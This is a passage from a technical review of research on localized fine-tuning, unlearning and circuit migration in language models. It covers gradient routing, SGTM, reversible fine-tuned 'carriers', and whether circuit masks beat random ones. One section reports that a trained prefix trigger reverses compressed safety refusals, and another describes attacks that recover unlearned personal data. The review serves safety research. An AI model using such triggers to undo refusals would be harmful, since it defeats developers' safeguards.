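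The scores near 0.5 are weaker evidence against AlphaEdit and MemFlex than they seem. Both methods select layers or modules, but LACUNA scatters each group's weights at random through the network. Every large module therefore contains about the same share of them, and even an ideal choice of modules couldn't raise the AUC by itself. However, Boglioni and colleagues also checked precision within the modules that each method could edit, and found no improvement. They ran AlphaEdit on layers 4 to 8 of both models because its designers had found that early-to-middle layers work best. They did no causal tracing of their own, so we can't tell from this result whether tracing would have found a better location in these models.

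### Whether the forgotten data comes back

For the resurfacing test, Boglioni and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about people whose details it had memorised but who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then prompted the model 200 times about each of the 100 people it was supposed to have forgotten, and counted a leak if the correct detail appeared even once.

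For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex left large parts of the forget set recoverable. SimNPO leaked less, and the oracle leaked least. But for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, despite its near-chance AUC. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model, which Boglioni and colleagues do not explain. The 7B model generally leaked much less than the 1B model, perhaps only because the attack was too weak for it.

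SimNPO and the oracle tended to leak the same people's details. In one comparison, they leaked driver's licence details for exactly the same set of people. The set was small, but the overlap suggests that some records are hard to remove whichever weights the training changes.

The oracle shows that a very simple objective can remove data cleanly when applied to the weights that store it. But the oracle also has a different objective from the methods it beats, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the mask. Testing this would require running the same objective with a random mask of equal size. Lee and colleagues ran this kind of control in their own experiment and found that the true region brought no measurable advantage in forgetting or retention. The two findings are compatible if the right location matters mainly for whether knowledge can return, as in the MLP example above,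 but SimNPO's results on numbers show that even this benefit is not consistent.

Both experiments also start by confining the data to chosen weights, which pretraining doesn't normally do. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that dense models may not store memories in very localized places, in which case there is no oracle mask to find. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data confine it in this way from the start.

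### Confining knowledge during pretraining

The technique for doing this is gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced and LACUNA adapts to inject its profiles. An ordinary gradient mask is the same for all training data. Gradient routing changes the mask with the data, so that each kind of text trains its own part of the network. In the simplest version, the model replaces an activation a with

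m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The result equals a whatever the mask m is, so the model's output doesn't change. With m = 1 the example can train the weights that produced a, and with m = 0 it can't do so through this activation.

Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to remove a topic from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons to some layers and routed the training updates from selected words in stories about forests and trees to those neurons. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

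The case for routing depends on unwanted text that the labels miss, since leaving labelled text out of the training data seems simpler. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, routing removed the topic better than filtering did. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption, in which unlabelled text on a topic also uses and trains the region that has specialised in that topic. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension.

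In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It trains a model the same way Wybitul and colleagues trained their biology models. Text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved heads and neurons, the model processes some harmless text with those parts switched off, and unlabelled text updates the whole model.

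After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The original method blocked gradients at activations, which also disturbed the training of earlier layers and still let unwanted text update the output matrices. SGTM computes every gradient normally, then discards those for the protected weights.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled text leaks past this scheme by training a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and then removing Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was

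965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

With filtering, leakage would be 1, because a filtered model learns from every unwanted token that the filter misses. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the finished model, gradients from unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated the reserved weights, as expected under absorption.

They also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia that had the same size and number of reserved components as Wybitul and colleagues' models. A weak filter left out articles labelled as biology, and a strict one also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A high number means successful removal in the biology column and collateral damage in the others.

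| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The numbers are negative because the filtered models were trained on the remaining text with the full compute budget. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and reduced knowledge of related sciences less than the strict filter did, but it was the only method that made the model worse at general knowledge.

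SGTM's removal of biology knowledge was also hard to undo. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. This took 50 steps after RMU, which had unlearned biology from a finished model, 325 after weak filtering, and 350 after either strict filtering or SGTM. The SGTM model therefore relearned biology about as slowly as a model that had never seen a biology article, which is stronger evidence of erasure than a high loss.

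The method's main drawback is that a developer has to choose before pretraining what to confine. Shilov and colleagues hoped that one training run could also supply a full version of the model for trusted users, but before removal their standard model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. Looser masking cut that penalty to 30% but made removal weaker (88%). Their models were too small for tests of dangerous capabilities, so the evidence is limited to losses. Like filtering, SGTM probably can't stop a user from supplying the missing information in the prompt.

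### Confining a fine-tuned behaviour

A behaviour added by fine-tuning offers a second chance, because the developer still has the model from before. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, first fine-tune normally and then squeeze the change into a small set of weights, which they call a carrier. If ΔW is the difference between the fine-tuned and the original weights, the new model is

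W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW

where M is a mask of ones and zeros and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Weights outside the mask return to their original values. The mask keeps or drops whole rows and columns of each matrix, and training minimises its size while holding the loss on the new behaviour below a fixed limit. It adjusts ΔW at the same time, which lets the behaviour move into the weights that remain. This made the masks 2.4 to 2.9 times as sparse as choosing a mask for a fixed ΔW.

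Lin and colleagues describe the carrier as necessary by construction, because removing it restores the original model exactly. To switch the behaviour off without changing the weights, they train a trigger of 20 vectors to place before the prompt. The trigger is trained to bring the carrier's activations and the model's predictions closer to those of the original model.

They tried this on four models. The table shows results for safety training, with the percentage of prompts refused at each stage.

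| Model | Share of mask set to zero | Original | Fine-tuned | Carrier only | Carrier with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 32.0 | 94.0 | 88.5 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 81% | 47.5 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 56.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 25.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 69.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 84% | 76.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 74.5 |

The carriers preserved nearly all the refusals. The trigger reversed most of the training in three models but under half of it in Mistral. A simpler behaviour, answering every prompt with "I don't know", survived compression almost perfectly, and the trigger nearly eliminated it in all four models.

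Shakespearean style compressed poorly. Only 30% to 55% of the mask could be set to zero, and the carriers still lost much of the style, scoring between 0.26 and 1.18 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.79 to 1.75 for the fine-tuned models. The trigger removed the remaining style but could also harm general ability, cutting the DeepSeek model's MMLU score from 55.4% to 37.4%. A style affects almost every word, so it may need changes in more of the network than a decision to refuse does.

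To see whether the carrier mattered, Lin and colleagues trained the same kind of trigger for ordinary fine-tuned models. In all six combinations of model and behaviour tested, triggers brought carrier models closer to the original than ordinary ones. For safety in Vicuna, the KL divergence from the original was 0.014 with the carrier and 0.363 without it, but in Mistral the figures were much closer, at 1.28 and 1.42. Training the trigger to target the carrier's activations made little difference, since a trigger trained only on the model's predictions did better in three of the six cases and equally well in another. The benefit seems to come from confining the change, and knowing its location seems to add little. Part of the benefit may also come from compression, which returns many weights to their original values and so leaves less change to reverse.

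Easy reversal is useful, but it also makes safety training more vulnerable to attack. Lin and colleagues warn that concentrating refusals in a few weights leaves an attacker fewer weights to target, and that refusals are reversed more completely when fewer weights carry them. An attacker would need access to the compressed model's internals to build the trigger, so they advise developers either to leave safety training spread across the network or not to release compressed models.

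## How circuits move during fine-tuning, and what freezing then blocks

A small invented example shows how a localization can be correct and still select the wrong weight to train. Take a model with two paths from input to output:

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0

The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is trained to output x₁ + 2x₂. Path 2 currently contributes nothing, so ablating it has no effect. A localization method will therefore select path 1, and the trainer will freeze path 2.

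If the loss is half the squared error, its average is

L = ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 2)²

which starts at 2. The gradient is w₁ − 1 = 0 for path 1 and w₂ − 2 = −2 for path 2. Restricted training stays at a loss of 2, because the only weight it can change has a gradient of zero. Free training raises w₂ to 2 and brings the loss to 0. Even a coin toss between the two paths would beat the localization, with an average final loss of 1.

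After free training, path 2 contributes more to the output than path 1, so a new search would rank path 2 first. This kind of change in the components that carry a task is called component migration.

The example is extreme because x₁ holds no information about x₂. If the two inputs had a correlation of 0.8, restricted training could raise w₁ to 2.6 and cut the loss to 0.72. Components of a language model often hold overlapping information, so freezing the wrong ones may weaken learning without stopping it.

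### Measuring how far a circuit moves

Chen and colleagues looked for this effect in *Navigating by Old Maps* (May 2026). They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and repeated the circuit search at regular intervals. The components of their circuits are single weight matrices, such as one head's query matrix or one layer's MLP output matrix. They used fifteen datasets as target or retained tasks. The main tests paired five targets (arithmetic, Boolean expressions, gendered pronouns, sentiment and ambiguous references) with one retained task, OpenBookQA's four-option science questions.

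They track the circuits with three measures. The first, circuit distance, starts from the effect I of each edge, which is how much the model's output scores change when patching replaces the signal along that edge. The distance adds up the changes in these effects over all edges:

circuit distance = Σ |I before training − I after training|

If two edges have effects of 0.6 and 0.1 before training and 0.2 and 0.5 afterwards, the unscaled distance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Rescaling this distance makes different tasks comparable.

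Circuit stability is the rank correlation between the edge effects found on two random samples, each a fifth of the target data. Chen and colleagues take a high correlation as a sign that the model has consolidated the task. A large distance and high stability would together mean that the model now consistently uses new components for the task.

Circuit conflict is the number of clashes that their logic solver finds between the target circuit and the retained circuit.

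Circuit distance is an imperfect measure of migration because it also rises when a circuit gets stronger without moving. If the two edges in the example had doubled to 1.2 and 0.2, the distance would be 0.7, nearly as large as before, even though the same edge would still contribute most of the effect.

### What moved when nothing was frozen

In the first set of experiments, Chen and colleagues trained all the weights. The table shows results for Mistral-7B on four target tasks. Induction means completing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, such as finishing "Petunia Durs" after "Vernon Dursley". Reversal means reversing a list, and FEVER and zsRE test factual knowledge.

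| Target task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversal | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Attention circuits changed more than MLP circuits on all four tasks. Chen and colleagues link this to earlier findings that attention heads tend to carry skills and MLPs tend to store knowledge. They conclude that circuits for skills move during training, while circuits for knowledge mostly stay in place. The table supports a broader version of this conclusion, since the MLP circuits also moved nearly twice as far on the two skills as on the two sets of facts.

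The gap between attention and MLPs is harder to interpret than the gap between tasks. Mistral-7B has 64 of these MLP matrices, two in each of its 32 layers, but thousands of attention matrices if each head is counted separately. The distance formula sums changes over edges without dividing by the number of edges, so attention could score higher partly because it has more edges.

Some of the distance may also come from the search rather than the training. Méloux and colleagues showed that repeated searches on an unchanged model find different edges, and the attention stabilities in the table are well below 1. Chen and colleagues don't report the distance between two searches of the same model on different samples, a figure that would show how much of the movement is noise. Another of their results suggests that noise is not the main cause. When they increased the IOI training data from 500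 to 100,000 examples, attention stability rose from 0.55 to 0.70, but the distance fell only from 1.57 to 1.50.

To test whether circuits move when the model has nothing left to learn, they took three tasks that Mistral already did well and trained it only on 500 examples that it answered correctly. The circuits still moved, though the attention part moved less than on three tasks that the model did badly at first. Attention distances were 0.80 for gendered pronouns, 1.05 for sentiment and 1.06 for ambiguous references, compared with 1.35 to 1.89 for the harder tasks. On pronouns, contrary to the usual pattern, the MLP part moved further than the attention part.

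Chen and colleagues see this as strong evidence that a circuit is never fixed. But accuracy on the three mastered tasks fell by 3 to 7 points during the training, so this migration looks more like drift than a move to components that the tasks needed. Some of the migration on other tasks may also be drift, and freezing a component that would only have drifted does no harm.

Part of the drift came from the retained tasks. When induction was the only objective, the attention distance was 1.43. With ten retained tasks added, it rose to 1.85, and the gain in induction accuracy shrank from 39 points to 23.

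### Located, random and free training

The second set of experiments compared three ways of fine-tuning Mistral-7B. Free training updated every weight. Located training updated the 800 components in the starting model's circuit. Random training updated 800 randomly chosen components, with the same proportions of attention and MLP matrices as the circuit. Matching the proportions matters because a single MLP matrix has over a hundred times as many weights as one head's query matrix.

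On arithmetic, training only the located components beat unrestricted training on both the target and the retained task, and it left fewer conflicts between the circuits. But it had no clear advantage over training randomly chosen components. Both kinds of restricted training also beat unrestricted training on the other four target tasks. Both increased the circuit distance, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign that freezing disrupts the circuit's normal development. A simpler explanation is that each trainable component has to change more when there are fewer of them.

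This result seems to contradict the many papers that report large benefits from localization. Chen and colleagues suggest that the edits in those papers mostly target knowledge, which sits in MLPs that hardly migrate, so a circuit found beforehand stays accurate. They tested this by unlearning one kind of knowledge, the biology questions in WMDP (WMDP-Bio), and one skill, induction. In the table, "forgotten" is the percentage of target questions the model answers wrongly, and "retained" is its accuracy on OpenBookQA.

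| Target and training | Forgotten | Retained | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, free | 68.5% | 46.7% | 0.84 | 0.57 | 1,055 |
| WMDP-Bio, random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 1.12 | 0.96 | 1,242 |
| WMDP-Bio, located | 73.6% | 45.7% | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1,091 |
| Induction, free | 87.3% | 32.4% | 1.25 | 0.89 | 1,233 |
| Induction, random | 95.2% | 35.9% | 1.59 | 1.05 | 1,153 |
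| Induction, located | 95.5% | 36.7% | 1.56 | 1.11 | 1,129 |

Located training beat random training by 2.0 points in forgetting and 1.6 in retention on WMDP-Bio, and by 0.3 and 0.8 points on induction. These differences fit the hypothesis, but they are small and come from one task of each kind. Random training also removed 95% of the induction answers, which left little room for located training to do better. On WMDP-Bio, free training retained the most, so neither restriction protected the other task there.

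In Lee and colleagues' experiments on unlearning facts stored in MLPs, training the region that actually stored them worked no better than training a random one, even though a static mask should work best in MLPs. Slow migration in MLPs may keep a mask accurate for longer, but that does not guarantee a better edit.

### Does freezing the wrong components explain the tie?

Chen and colleagues' explanation for the arithmetic result resembles the two-path example. In their account, the mask captures only some of the components that training would come to rely on and freezes the rest, so it does no better than a random mask. This would explain why located and random training perform equally well, but not why free training does worse than both, since free training does best in the two-path example. Freezing must therefore also have a benefit that outweighs whatever it blocks. Chen and colleagues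 suggest that training fewer weights makes optimisation easier.

They tested their explanation further by varying the number of trainable components from 500 to 4,000 on arithmetic. If the problem is that small circuits leave out components needed later, larger circuits should include more of them and outperform random selections. They report that located training did best, and surpassed random training, at about 3,000 to 3,500 components.

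The results provide little support for this. Across the nine sizes, target accuracy ranged from 71% to 76% for located components and from 72% to 75% for random ones. Training 500 components, about an eighth of the total, gave much the same accuracy as training nearly all of them, so freezing the rest seems to have blocked little. At 3,000 to 3,500 components, the circuit covers almost 80% of the model. A random selection of that size would contain about 80% of the located components, so the choice of components can make little difference.

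Accuracy on the retained task, OpenBookQA, was between 24% and 27% at every size, with either kind of mask. Guessing would give 25%, since each question has four options. The arithmetic experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a mask protects other abilities, because the model either had no ability left to protect on this test or had stopped answering in the expected format.

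The result at the largest size also fits poorly with the main comparison. At 4,000 components, over nine-tenths of the total can change, so accuracy should approach that of free training, but it stayed in the same range as with 500. Perhaps the weights that only free training updates, such as the embeddings, cause most of the damage. The descriptions of the arithmetic task are also inconsistent. In one experiment the model starts below 40% and gains 33 points, but in the comparison of masks its accuracy never exceeds the starting value.

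A cleaner test of blocking is to drop the retained task, since free training then has nothing to balance against the target. Chen and colleagues did this for induction. After ten epochs, accuracy was 88% with free training, 89% with located training and 92% with random training. Freezing most of the model did not prevent it from learning the task. The order of the three means little, because accuracy in the random run had dropped from 81% to 67% in the previous epoch before jumping to 92%. (The circuits again moved further in the restricted runs, with final distances of about 1.7, compared with 1.35 in the free run.)

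The experiments show that the circuit, as measured by these methods, changes during fine-tuning, and that choosing components by their current role worked little better than choosing them at random. They don't show that the first finding causes the second. Capacity recruitment, in which components outside the circuit learn the task, could produce the same similarity in results without any blocking, because almost any sufficiently large set of components would then be good enough.

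### The interference account

If the choice of components hardly matters, the benefit of restricted training must come from the freezing itself. Chen, Zhu and Wang's interference theory, published in November 2026 in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation*, may explain how freezing helps.

Superposition works as long as few features occur together. A narrow training set breaks this condition, because some features then appear together in almost every example. Training can merge two such features into one direction at little cost on that dataset. Suppose features a and b start at right angles and merge into the direction halfway between them. When ordinary text contains only a, the model now represents it as

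½a + ½b

The false half of b can raise the score of a wrong token above that of the right one.

Freezing limits how far this goes. For text unrelated to the target task, with activation h₀, the change that fine-tuning makes to a layer's output is roughly

Δh = Σ ΔWᵢh₀ (weights relevant to the task) + Σ ΔWⱼh₀ (other weights)

Freezing the other weights removes the second sum and leaves the first.

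Chen, Zhu and Wang argue that the second sum is the larger source of damage. They estimate that a model needs few weight changes to connect a task's features to the right outputs, and that most of the other changes either cancel small amounts of interference on the training data or are drift. They cite DARE, a method that randomly discards 90% to 99% of the weight changes after fine-tuning and scales up the rest. At 90%, it multiplies each remaining change by ten, so the total stays the same on average. If most changes are unnecessary, freezing almost any large part of the model might help, which would explain why random masks do so well.

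If the theory is strictly true, however, a good localization should work better than a random one. A located mask freezes only irrelevant weights, whereas a random mask leaves many of them trainable. The two would perform equally well only if most weights serve both relevant and irrelevant features, or if localization can't separate relevant weights from irrelevant ones.

The experiments in the same paper give the theory limited support. Chen, Zhu and Wang compared full fine-tuning with CLUE, the unlearning method that separates forget and retain circuits, set to freeze half of the parameters. They trained Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on 14 tasks and measured retained abilities on 44 other benchmarks. CLUE's average retained accuracy was only 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points higher, depending on the model and the group of tasks. When Mistral was trained on school maths problems, CLUE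 scored 40.5% on the target task, against 37.5% for full fine-tuning, and 40.1% against 39.1% on the retained benchmarks. They did not test freezing a random half of the parameters, so this small benefit could come from the choice of components or from the freezing alone.

DARE did worse than full fine-tuning, lowering average retained accuracy on the eight language-understanding tasks by roughly 2 to 3 points in each model. Discarding random changes after training differs from preventing them during training, because the surviving changes developed alongside the discarded ones. But if most of the discarded changes were harmful drift, removing them should have helped.

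In the most direct test of the theory, Chen, Zhu and Wang counted the errors it predicts, which are wrong tokens that scored below the right one before fine-tuning and above it afterwards, for each token in the general benchmarks. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems produced 2.321 million such reversals, and CLUE produced 2.322 million. The totals were also nearly equal after training on code, and slightly higher for CLUE after training on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A loss term that directly penalises these shifts cut the number of reversals by about a third on the maths task. Freezing half of the model did not measurably reduce interference here, though interference may well cause forgetting.

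### Existing circuits get stronger and gain new parts

Earlier work had suggested that fine-tuning leaves circuits largely intact. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The prompt places seven objects in lettered boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and ends with a question about what one box contains. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that alone matched the full model's accuracy. They then ran the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, with the other heads set to their average outputs and all MLPs left active.

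| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Original 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0% or 1%. The old circuit still worked after fine-tuning, and it worked better in the arithmetic models than in the original model, Llama-7B. When Prakash and colleagues copied the circuit's activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, Llama-7B became more accurate. They traced most of the gain to better information about the queried object's position, which the circuit's heads already used in the original model.

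But the original 72 heads account for only part of the improvement. Goat's accuracy is 16 points above Llama's. With only those heads active, the gain is 7 points, and the remaining 9 depend on other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including most of the original 72. Freezing everything outside the first circuit would have kept about a hundred of those heads from changing.

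None of these models had trained on the box task itself, and Llama-7B could already do it fairly well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that circuits may change more when a model has a lot to learn. They chose arithmetic tasks that their models did badly at first. On number sequences, for example, full fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B from 15.7% to 91.5%. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the edges at successive checkpoints during training, and measured turnover as

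change rate = average number of nodes (or edges) changed between checkpoints / number in the first circuit

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the new nodes appeared in the middle and later layers, while the earliest layers barely changed. The changes slowed as accuracy improved. Edges also changed more than nodes when Wang and colleagues used other efficient fine-tuning methods, trained all the weights, or switched to GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

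This is encouraging for located training if it means that the same components form new connections, since a mask that covers the right heads and MLPs would still allow them to connect differently. But the two rates are not fully comparable, because a node counts as unchanged if it keeps even one edge. A head could lose nine of its ten connections and gain nine others without affecting the node rate. With a fixed 5% cut-off, small changes in score can also swap edges in and out of the circuit.

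Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from what they measure. The table shows how each measure responds to three possible changes.

| Change during training | Circuit distance | Faithfulness of the old circuit | Turnover of nodes and edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same edges get stronger | Rises | Stays high | Little or none |
| New components join the old ones | Rises | Falls somewhat | Rises |
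| New components replace the old ones | Rises | Falls sharply | Rises |

Circuit distance cannot distinguish between the three. Prakash and colleagues' results fit a mixture of the first two, and the large distances that Chen and colleagues found are compatible with it. To show that new components had replaced the old ones, Chen and colleagues would need to run the original circuit in the fine-tuned model and find that it no longer worked.

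### Two routes to a newly learned fact

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but circuit searches compare activations. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, therefore swap weights instead. Their method, dynamic weight grafting, runs the original model but uses the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens, and optionally only in chosen components. Activation patching overwrites everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream at the patched point, whereas a graft changes only what the grafted component adds.

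In one study, researchers used fine-tuning to teach four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters about 1,000 invented films with real actors, then gave them prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". They counted an answer as correct if the co-star's name was among the five most probable next tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none.

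Each place supports its own route to the answer. In the enrichment route, the model adds the new information while processing the actor's name, and the original weights can then read it out. In the recall route, the model processes the name with its original weights and retrieves the co-star at the end of the prompt. One route alone was sometimes enough to produce the right answer. The recall route alone reached 53% accuracy in Gemma, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model, and the enrichment route alone reached 28% in GPT-2 XL. Gentler fine-tuning on a mixture that included ordinary text produced the same pattern, but each route alone was weaker.

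A gradient mask cannot reproduce this division by position, because a transformer applies the same weights to every token. Nief and colleagues therefore also looked for the components behind the recall route. They needed one model that had learned the format of the task but not the answers, and another that had learned both. A model trained on "A starred with B" usually fails to learn "B starred with A", so they trained the first model on one order of the names and tested it on the other. They trained the second model on both orders, then grafted parts of it into the first at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, grafting the attention output matrices and the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the accuracy. Accuracy fell noticeably when they left out the output matrices.

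Learning new facts changed late MLPs and the attention matrices that write to the residual stream, far from the early and middle layers where ROME and lookup-based unlearning make their edits. This complicates the idea that knowledge stays in MLPs while attention handles skills. A mask over the early MLPs would freeze the recall route, but training might still store the facts through enrichment. Having two routes also makes a fact learned this way harder to remove, as with any backup, because one route may still supply the fact after the other is disabled.

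The studies by Prakash, Wang and Nief and their colleagues agree with Chen and colleagues that unrestricted fine-tuning changes more than the components that would have stood out before training. The additional components are heads for tracking objects, new nodes in the middle and later layers for arithmetic, and late output matrices and MLPs for new facts. But none of the first three groups repeated the training with these components frozen, so their results don't show whether the models needed them or used them only because they were free to change.

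## Predicting which components training will need

A circuit search can only find components that the model already uses. If a model can't yet do arithmetic, it has no arithmetic circuit, so a search will pick out whatever affects its wrong answers. The circuit for a new skill appears only after training, when it is too late to guide that training. Researchers have tried to get around this by taking the circuit from a model that has already learned the task, or by predicting it from a very short training run.

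### Taking the circuit from a trained model

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic without restrictions and searched the fine-tuned model for a circuit. They then trained only that circuit's components in the original model. Accuracy on both arithmetic and the retained task was clearly higher than when they used the original model to choose which components to train.

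The result fits the paper's explanation that static masks fail because of component migration, but it covers only one task. The test is a diagnostic rather than a practical method, because running it requires a model already trained on the task. Before anyone tries to predict which components training will need, the test can show whether choosing better components would help.

Wang and colleagues' study of arithmetic fine-tuning provides independent evidence that it would. Their method, CircuitLoRA, compares the circuits before and after fine-tuning and picks the five layers whose edges changed most. It then trains the original model again, using LoRA matrices of rank 32 in those layers and rank 8 elsewhere (a higher rank means more trainable numbers). On five arithmetic tasks, this beat giving the extra rank to five random layers by 0.5 to 10.5 percentage points, with an average of 4.0.

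Another version of the method doesn't need a model trained on the target task. For two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, it chose the layers by combining the circuits for addition or subtraction and for multiplication or division. Accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 67.2% using the two-step task's own circuit and 62.3% using random layers. So the circuits for simpler skills can partly predict where the circuit for a more complex skill will develop.

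*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) reports a similar check on individual weights. Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding good answers, changed only 5% to 30% of the weights in these experiments. When the run was repeated on the same data with all the other weights frozen, average accuracy was 41.9%, up from 40.3% in the first run, with one algorithm and 72.2%, up from 69.8%, with another. The final weights were almost identical to those of the first run.

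This result is not very surprising, because the frozen weights were the ones that had not changed in the first run. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also attribute much of the apparent sparsity to rounding, since the models' number format loses very small changes. The sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. The approach would help little with ordinary fine-tuning, which left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged in Mukherjee and colleagues' measurements.

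### Extrapolating from a brief run

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict the final circuit without training the model fully. Hang Chen is the lead author of both this paper and *Navigating by Old Maps*. The method

1. trains the model for one pass over 1% of the data, at 1% of the normal learning rate (the probing run);
2. subtracts the original weights θ from the new ones to get the change Δθ;
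3. uses attribution patching to estimate each component's current effect on the output, E(θ);
4. estimates how that effect would change as the weights change, S(θ);
5. multiplies Δθ by a factor K to imitate a longer run, and predicts each component's effect at that point;
6. averages the predictions for ten random values of K and ranks the components.

The prediction is

predicted effect = E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

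The first term is what static localization would measure. S is the gradient of E with respect to the weights, so S · KΔθ would be the change in the component's effect if its sensitivity stayed constant. Because the sensitivity also changes, the formula averages the sensitivity at the start and end of the extrapolated run, using the trapezoidal rule for approximating an integral.

Suppose component A has an effect of w², where w is a single weight now equal to 0.1, and component B has a constant effect of 0.3. Static localization ranks B first, since A's effect is only 0.01. If the probing run raises w by 0.01, then K = 90 takes it to 1.0. The sensitivity, 2w, rises from 0.2 to 2.0, so the prediction for A is

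0.01 + ½ (0.2 + 2.0) × 0.9 = 1.00

and A overtakes B. But with K = 40, w reaches only 0.5 and the prediction is 0.25, which leaves B ahead. The ranking can therefore depend on how far the method extrapolates.

Chen and colleagues use the ranking in two ways. In the first, they train the top 20% of single weights (which they call neurons) and freeze the rest. In the second, they give higher-ranked weight matrices more LoRA capacity, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 32 and an average of 8. The second method doesn't exclude any component from training, so it tests how to distribute capacity more than whether to freeze components.

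### Where the extrapolation can fail

The formula assumes that training continues in the direction of its first small steps and that every weight moves K times as far as in the probing run. A long training run may change direction once it has corrected the easiest errors. Mistral's initial accuracy was near zero on a true-or-false task and on seven-option arithmetic questions, well below chance. The model probably wasn't answering in the required format, so the probing run may mostly identify the weights it needs to learn that format.

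Some evidence suggests that weights follow nearly straight paths during RL. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) found that the main part of the weight change grew almost linearly with the number of steps, and used the first 125 steps to predict the weights at step 500 or 1,000. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) also predicts the final update from early training. But both methods require a substantial stretch of real training first. Zhu and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning changes different weights from RL and distorts the structure of the weight matrices more, so the near-linear pattern may not hold for supervised fine-tuning.

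The extrapolation may also cover only a small part of the training. Common optimisers take steps proportional to the learning rate, and Chen and colleagues use values of K up to about 80. That moves the weights roughly as far as one pass over the same 1% of the data would at 80% of the normal learning rate, whereas the actual training makes three passes over all the data. If so, the method predicts which components matter early in training, and its success depends on those components still mattering at the end.

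Several smaller approximations add to the error. The trapezoidal rule works well only if sensitivity changes fairly steadily. Chen and colleagues expect its errors to have little effect on the ranking because they should be similar across components, but the errors could easily differ between components. The method also avoids computing second derivatives by using the difference between the probing model's gradients and the original model's. In their tests, this shortcut gave circuits closer to the fine-tuned model's than the exact calculation did, which is surprising if the formula works for the reasons they give.

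It would be simpler to build a model with weights θ + KΔθ and measure its attribution patching score directly, which could avoid some of these problems. The formula approximates that score, because S is the gradient of E and integrating it along any path gives the difference in E between the two ends. Chen and colleagues don't report a comparison between the formula's result and the direct measurement.

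### Accuracy on Mistral-7B

The main controls use the same training method but change how it selects or ranks components. The table shows percent accuracy on BOOL, a set of true-or-false logic expressions, and on arithmetic with two to five digits.

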